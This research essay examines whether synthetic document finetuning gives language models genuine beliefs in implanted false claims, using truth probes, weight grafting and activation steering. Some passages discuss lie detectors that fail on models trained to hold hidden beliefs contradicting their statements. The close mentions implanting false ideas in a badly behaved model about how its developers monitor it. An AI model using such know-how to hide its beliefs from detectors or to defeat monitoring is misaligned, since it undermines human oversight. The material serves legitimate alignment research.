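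If a model recalls a fact only in response to a particular cue, that is also weak evidence of a reflex. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model on the same invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". One copy had already been trained on other capitals in five formats, and the other had been trained on them only as statements. Both copies completed the statements almost perfectly. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", the copy trained on five formats was right 97.7% of the time, and the other was never right.

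The second copy had learned the capitals about as well as the other copy had, even though it looks like a clear case of a reflex when taken alone. It lacked a general way of retrieving facts in the format where it scored 0%. Jang and colleagues raised its accuracy in that format to 96.3% by replacing only the activation just before the answer with the activation from the statement format. The same replacement at the country's name had no effect. A single direction accounted for much of the improvement, and one derived from birth years worked almost as well on capitals.

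### Both routes can feed reasoning

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) provide the most direct evidence against the inference in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo on new facts and tested whether it could draw conclusions that combine a new fact with a known one. For example, after learning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, the model should conclude that people in his city speak Japanese. If it learns instead that he is the mayor of Tokyo, it should conclude that he is the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

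Answering the question about language requires recalling the new fact first, while the question about the temple requires recalling it last. Feng and colleagues estimated how much each component's fine-tuned weights would improve the answer if the rest of the network kept its old weights. This is close to weight grafting, but they approximated the effect to save computation. The useful changes were in early and middle layers at the person's name for the question about language, and in late layers at the last token for the question about the temple.

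The researchers confirmed this by fine-tuning only some of the layers. When they trained only the early layers, the model could draw conclusions that need the new fact first but not those that need it last. Training only the late layers had the opposite effect. Ordinary fine-tuning stored each fact in both places.

| Prompt | Steps | Where the claim would have to be stored |
|---|---|---|
| "In Celsius, the right oven temperature for a cake is" | Cake → 450°F (new) → 232°C (known) | Early layers |
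| "The right oven temperature for the dessert that holds birthday candles is" | Dessert with candles → cake (known) → 450°F (new) | Late layers |

A model could therefore still use a claim stored only in late layers to make an inference, not just recite it, even when the prompt never mentions cakes. But it would fail on the Celsius question unless it wrote out "450°F" first, after which every layer could use the number.

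Failure on such questions doesn't establish a reflex either, because models can learn two facts and still be unable to combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models that had learned two synthetic facts from separate documents could not combine them without writing out their reasoning. They had some success when the same documents contained both facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces similar failures to a mismatch between what the lower layers produce and what the upper layers can use. Training the upper layers further on single facts, with no two-step questions, improved the results.

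Changing a fact where the network stores it is not enough to produce a deep belief. AlphaEdit, a direct editing method, is an almost pure case of enrichment, so its edits should produce deep beliefs if enrichment amounted to a changed world model. But Sutradhar and Roger note that in Slocum and colleagues' comparison, only SDF produced deep beliefs by every measure. The comparison used long claims, which put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, so it doesn't show that enrichment is unimportant.

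### From films to implanted claims

Nief and colleagues studied facts that models learned from short, templated texts, and they did not graft weights from an SDF model in any of these experiments. Most of their facts also had no existing knowledge to displace. The exception is a dataset that shuffled the casts of real films, so that Keanu Reeves appeared in *The Departed* alongside Meryl Streep. The results were similar, which surprised the researchers. But the conflict is milder than in the cake claim, where a model can't accept 450°F as the standard temperature and also keep 350°F. "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with" has many correct answers, so a model can add Streep without giving up any of the others.

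SDF also mixes ordinary web pages into the training data. When Nief and colleagues trained more gently and added web text and film reviews, each route alone restored less. An SDF claim may therefore depend more on both routes together than the film facts do, which would make it even harder to assign to either one.

Grafting and truth probes also test different abilities. In the film experiments the model has to produce a missing name, whereas a probe classifies a statement that already contains the answer. A researcher could combine the two by running "Cakes bake at 450°F." through the original model with SDF weights only at "Cakes", then only at the full stop, and applying a probe each time. This would show which weights make the probe classify the claim as true. Asking the Celsius question with the same grafts would show whether those weights also support an inference.

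## Does a reading of "true" show that the model believes the claim?

Suppose a truth probe classifies "Cakes bake at 450°F" as true after SDF. We need four premises to conclude from this reading that the model's picture of the world has changed.

1. The truth direction tracks what the model treats as true, and not some other property that true statements tend to share.
2. It still does so after fine-tuning, for statements about cakes as well as for general knowledge.
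3. The model uses this representation when it reasons.
4. The model's connected beliefs, such as how long a cake needs in the oven, have changed to fit.

A model that has only learned to assert the claim by reflex could give the same reading if the direction tracks something other than truth, or if the model never uses it. If the direction does track truth and the model uses it, but the connected beliefs haven't changed, the model has gained an isolated belief, which is more than a reflex but less than a changed world model.

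Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief:

- **Accuracy:** its readings are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** its readings respect logic, so that a statement and its negation get opposite readings and rewording a statement makes no difference.
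- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding it works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model draws on it when working out what to write.

A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The first three conditions mainly concern whether the direction tracks truth before and after fine-tuning.

### What else the direction could track

A probe can learn any property that matches the labels in its training data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed how easily this happens. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. Four layers from the end of the network, a classifier trained on other subjects correctly labeled 82% of simple scientific statements, but only 37% of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". After they added the original scientific statements and 550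 negated sentences about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to 57%.

They list many properties that would match the labels as well as truth does, including "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". Researchers can rule out some of these by adding examples where the property and truth differ, as Marks and Tegmark did with negations. Common belief is much harder to rule out, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and people generally believe those.

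Dropping the labels doesn't solve the problem. Burns and colleagues' method relies instead on the probabilities of a statement and its negation adding up to one. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on simple sentences, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, which is close to chance. In the last layer, the probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not", giving an average of 0.97 to sentences without it and 0.04 to sentences with it. Coherence of this kind can't single out truth, because for any property C, such as being commonly believed,

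Pr(true and C) + Pr(not both true and C) = 1.

Implanted claims make this problem worse. SDF changes what the model has seen textbooks assert, whether or not it changes the model's representation of truth. A probe that tracks whether textbooks assert a claim would then classify 450°F as true, and might well classify 350°F as false. Training on documents that describe 450°F as a widespread mistake, repeated in most textbooks, would help separate the two properties. After that training, a probe should classify 450°F as true if it tracks common belief, but not if it tracks truth.

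Probes can also respond to what a particular speaker would say rather than to what is true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 replies from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came with the same character prompt.

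### How predicting text can produce a truth direction

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a system trained only to predict the next word might still represent truth, because tracking truth could help it predict. In their view, critics who doubt this confuse what training rewards with how the system earns the reward. Evolution selects for reproduction, for example, yet people track the truth about many things because it helps them survive.

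The toy model by Ravfogel and colleagues shows how this could happen in a network. In an example such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo", both attributes are correct with probability ρ and random otherwise. A network that has memorised the capitals can recognise "France, Rome" as a random example and avoid betting heavily on "Tokyo". When there are many possible attributes, keeping track of whether the example is true saves

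H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits in predicting the last token. The saving is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it is one bit. At ρ = 0.99 it is only about 0.08 bits, but the network still learned to track truth. This took about 7,500 training batches, compared with about 1,000 for memorising the pairs.

In the simplest version of the network, we can follow the computation by hand. Let g(x) be the attribute that the network has stored for subject x, and let g⁻¹(y) be the subject it has stored for attribute y. The vector e stands for a subject and u for an attribute. If we set all the strengths to 1, the layer adds

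−e(x) + u(g(x)) for the subject, and e(g⁻¹(y)) − u(y) for the attribute.

For "France, Paris", the vectors cancel and sum to zero. For "France, Rome", four different vectors are left over, and the squared length of their sum is 4. A normalisation step then rescales the activation to a fixed length. When less is left over from the first pair, the prediction for the second attribute takes up a larger share of the activation, so the network predicts more confidently. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that true and false pairs can't be separated linearly in this network without the normalisation step.

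Llama 3 8B's behavior fits this account. The model gave the correct completion of a sentence about 4.5 times less probability when two false sentences came first than when true ones did. However, many other mechanisms could produce the same sensitivity to context, and the researchers present theirs as only one possible explanation.

### What the toy model implies for a consistent falsehood

False attributes in the toy data are random, whereas an SDF corpus repeats the same false attribute thousands of times. The predictions below about such a corpus are inferences from the toy mechanism, not results from the paper.

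Marking the new documents as false would not help the network predict them, because in a false context it spreads its probability over all attributes. With the 512 attributes used in the main experiments, the loss would be 9 bits per prediction. Storing 450°F as the attribute of cakes reduces this loss to almost zero, so training should rewrite g. The truth reading would then change too, without the network having to learn a new truth direction.

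The table shows the squared length of what is left over for each pair. A lower number means a truer reading.

| What fine-tuning has changed | "Cakes, 450°F" | "Cakes, 350°F" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| The temperature stored for cakes | 2 | 2 |
| That, and the subject stored for each temperature | 0 | 4 |

A complete rewrite reverses the two readings, the pattern Slocum and colleagues found for most SDF claims. If fine-tuning changes only the link from cakes to temperature, both statements get intermediate readings. The reversal curse could cause this one-way change if the documents always mention cakes before the temperature.

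Training on a consistent corpus might also weaken the separation between true and false statements in general. When every training example was true (ρ = 1), the fully trained networks never developed a truth direction, because it would not have improved their predictions. The simplest version, with fixed attention, did develop one. An SDF corpus is similar once the network has memorised it, because every statement about the implanted claim then matches what the network has stored. This would fit the weaker separation in small Llama models after SDF, and the similar weakening after training on correct mathematics problems. It doesn't explain why training on ordinary dialogues had no such effect.

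The toy model also gives us reason to doubt that we can learn much more from a probe than from a model's answers. The network's answer and its truth reading both depend on the same stored pair, so any training that changes the answer to 450°F would tend to change the reading too. But a large model may also draw on related knowledge, such as how quickly batter burns, when it represents a statement as true, and we would then learn more from its reading than from its answer. We can't use the toy network to test whether this happens, because it has only one kind of fact.

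### Whether the direction keeps its meaning after fine-tuning

Refitting a probe on the fine-tuned model shows that some direction still separates true from false general knowledge, but not that this direction represents the same thing for claims about cakes.

Suppose that fine-tuning had reversed the truth direction for all statements about baking. The probe would classify the 450°F claim as true and the 350°F claim as false, but it would also classify "Cakes contain flour" as false and "Cakes contain gravel" as true. Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that flips with the subject as a different way of decoding, so this model would fail their uniformity condition. Unlike control claims about sloths, claims about baking that the documents neither mention nor contradict could reveal the problem, and they would be easy to add to any of the probing experiments.

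*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) gives a more serious reason for doubt. It studied 13 reasoning models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict their statements. The models' written reasoning confirmed these beliefs, which also carried over to tasks outside the training data. The study tested four lie detectors: two activation probes, a classifier based on token probabilities, and a language model that judged the written reasoning. When 31 open-weight models were prompted to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on the more capable ones. On the models with trained-in hidden beliefs, the probes and the token classifier did much worse. Only the judge remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the method of confirming the beliefs favoured ones visible in written reasoning.

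An SDF model with an assertion reflex would closely resemble these models, since it would say 450°F while treating 350°F as correct. If probes often miss such a conflict when training has created it, a reading of "true" is weaker evidence against a reflex than the probes' good performance on general knowledge suggests. The comparison is imperfect because lie detectors classify a model's replies, whereas the standard probe classifies single statements. The detectors may also have failed for reasons specific to how those 13 models were trained.

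It is also unclear what an accurate probe should report about an implanted claim. Herrmann and Levinstein check accuracy on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, but SDF is meant to give it a false one. They acknowledge that a model trained on synthetic data might form very inaccurate beliefs, and suggest that it may then be better to ask whether its beliefs are reasonable given its evidence. By that standard, the low scores for the most egregious claims need not count against the model. A few tens of thousands of documents about an inverse cube law, for example, are weak evidence against everything else it has read about physics.

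### Whether the model uses the representation

A model can contain information that it does not believe. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. His nephew can forecast share prices very well by reversing the uncle's predictions. The nephew's forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle trades on his own predictions. Similarly, a probe could extract accurate information from a model's activations even though the model itself uses that information quite differently.

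The philosopher Harding gives three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use it, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Implanted claims are a good test of the last condition, because a false claim that gets a reading of "true" looks like misrepresentation.

To test whether the model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change the activations. Marks and Tegmark did this by adding or subtracting the truth direction θ. They gave the model two labelled examples, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'. This statement is: FALSE", followed by a new statement for it to label. They scaled θ so that adding it to the average activation for false statements would produce the same probe output as the average activation for true ones.

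For each group of statements, they calculated D, the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). The effect of the shift on false statements is

effect = (D_false after shift − D_false) / (D_true − D_false).

In an invented example, D is 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. If the shift raises D for the false ones to 0.36, the effect is 0.96 / 1.2 = 0.8. The table gives some of the results for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, all measured on statements about Spanish words.

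| Training data for the direction | Probe | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Comparisons between numbers | Mass-mean | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.18 | 0.46 |

A direction found on statements about cities can change how the model labels translations, which is good evidence that the model uses something general. But the direction for likely text, which has little to do with truth, scored 0.68 at changing labels from false to true. This may be because truth and likelihood are strongly correlated in the Spanish statements (r = 0.95), so the test can't fully separate them.

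The task is also narrow, because the model only had to write TRUE or FALSE. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test. If a shift makes "Umbrellas help keep people dry" read as false, a model that uses this representation should stop recommending an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. Ravfogel and colleagues came somewhat closer to this in Llama 3 8B. They took the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, multiplied it by three, and added it to all the activations in layer 11. The model became more likely to complete a sentence correctly, even after misleading sentences.

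In their main probing experiments on implanted claims, Slocum and colleagues read activations but do not report shifting them along a truth direction. Such an experiment could start with a prompt that contains "Cakes bake at 450°F" and a request for a recipe. If the recipe depends on the truth reading, subtracting the truth direction θ from the activations at the end of the statement should move an SDF model's recipe back towards 350°F. Making a similar shift on a genuine fact would show how large an effect to expect.

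This design is limited because a model usually isn't given such a statement to evaluate. When it writes code for a smart oven, it has to retrieve a temperature and may never represent the sentence "Cakes bake at 450°F". In the toy network, too, the answer comes from the stored pair, and the truth signal only affects how confidently the network gives it. A model's knowledge of baking could therefore have changed thoroughly even if the model makes little use of the truth direction when it applies that knowledge. Finding no effect would be evidence against the probe as a measure of belief, but not necessarily against world-model change.

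The next table compares the evidence on the four conditions for ordinary knowledge and for implanted claims.

| Condition | Ordinary knowledge | Implanted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High on simple statements | Hard to apply, because the claim is false by design |
| Coherence | Poor on negations in early probes, better in later ones | Reference claims often read as false when implanted ones read as true, but related claims and their opposites give uneven results |
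| Uniformity | Good across simple topics in larger models | Probes trained on general knowledge give similar results for many claims, with controls mostly on unrelated subjects |
| Use | Shifting the direction changes true/false labels | Tests of behaviour, without shifts along the truth direction in the main experiments |

### Whether connected beliefs have changed

Most of the evidence on connected beliefs in large models comes from behaviour. Besides setting practical tasks such as the oven code, Slocum and colleagues asked about consequences of an implanted claim without mentioning the claim, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs for its ovens. They also asked for rough numerical estimates that should change if the claim were true, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, since how hot ovens run affects how long they last. SDF models often answered in line with the implanted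 claims on all three kinds of test, although less often for egregious claims.

Another of their experiments shows that a model can assert a claim without integrating it equally well. They generated 40,000 documents each time but varied the number of different prompts. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Greater variety made little difference to the answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on the tests of integration. A model trained on paraphrases may therefore assert 450°F about as readily as one trained on varied documents, yet apply it much less. Varied documents may help partly because they state more of the claim's consequences outright, but that is less likely to explain better estimates of things several steps removed from the claim, such as the maintenance budget.

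The gravity claim shows that a model can apply an implanted claim widely without having a settled belief in it. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku, a Llama model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to find what was false in a text that stated the law, it correctly picked out the law. The wording of the request can't fully explain this result. It suggests that something in the text is false, which might prompt a model to object to anything unusual, but models with more plausible implanted claims usually failed to find the falsehood when given the same request.

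Unrelated remarks around a question did not weaken SDF beliefs, so the gravity model's position probably changed because it was asked to judge the law, not simply because the prompt changed. It may have kept both laws, using the implanted one for calculations and the older one for assessing a formula. If so, a truth reading taken in only one of these situations would miss the law used in the other.

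If connected beliefs still contradicted an implanted claim, longer reasoning might reveal the contradiction. Slocum and colleagues tested this with six claims implanted in Qwen3-32B, including two egregious ones. They had the model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions, but the extra reasoning made almost no difference. However, the model rarely reversed any conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning, true or false, which weakens this result as evidence of integration.

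How much connected beliefs should change is also a philosophical question. The tests of related claims in small Llama models rely on something like the standard Bayesian rule, under which a model that learns the implanted claim I should change its probability for a related claim B from P(B) to P(B | I). Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require such consistency while training is changing a model's weights, and they note that philosophers disagree about whether even people are bound by it. If the model's probabilities for related claims don't change, that is evidence against world-model change in the sense used here, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't believe the implanted claim.

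### Belief as a matter of degree

The gravity results fit the view that language models have many belief-like tendencies but no clear-cut beliefs. A model might tend to use a claim in calculations, repeat it when asked and abandon it when challenged, with no further fact about whether it *really* believes the claim. If this is right, even a perfect probe couldn't settle whether the model believes it.

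But we can still compare beliefs by degree. Herrmann and Levinstein say that the better a representation meets their conditions, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. Slocum and colleagues define the depth of an implanted belief as the degree to which it behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. The probe's output p doesn't measure this degree by itself, because the probe is trained to match the labels, not any confidence the model has.

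Two claims are easy to compare when one does at least as well as the other on every test. For example, a plausible false event can be implanted by SDF or stated in a persuasive prompt. In both cases, the standard probe usually classifies the event as true and models use it in related tasks, but they tend to maintain it against counterarguments only when it was implanted by SDF. We can therefore call the SDF belief deeper without deciding how much depth counts as belief.

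Two claims are harder to rank when each does better on a different test. The inverse cube law influenced estimates about distant planets but failed when the model examined it directly. Another claim might survive direct examination but have no effect on related tasks. Which is closer to a genuine belief depends partly on why we want to know. If the goal is to replace a model's knowledge of a dangerous procedure, the false version needs to appear whenever the model attempts the procedure. If we instead want a badly behaved model to hold false ideas about how its developers monitor it, those ideas need to survive the model's scrutiny.
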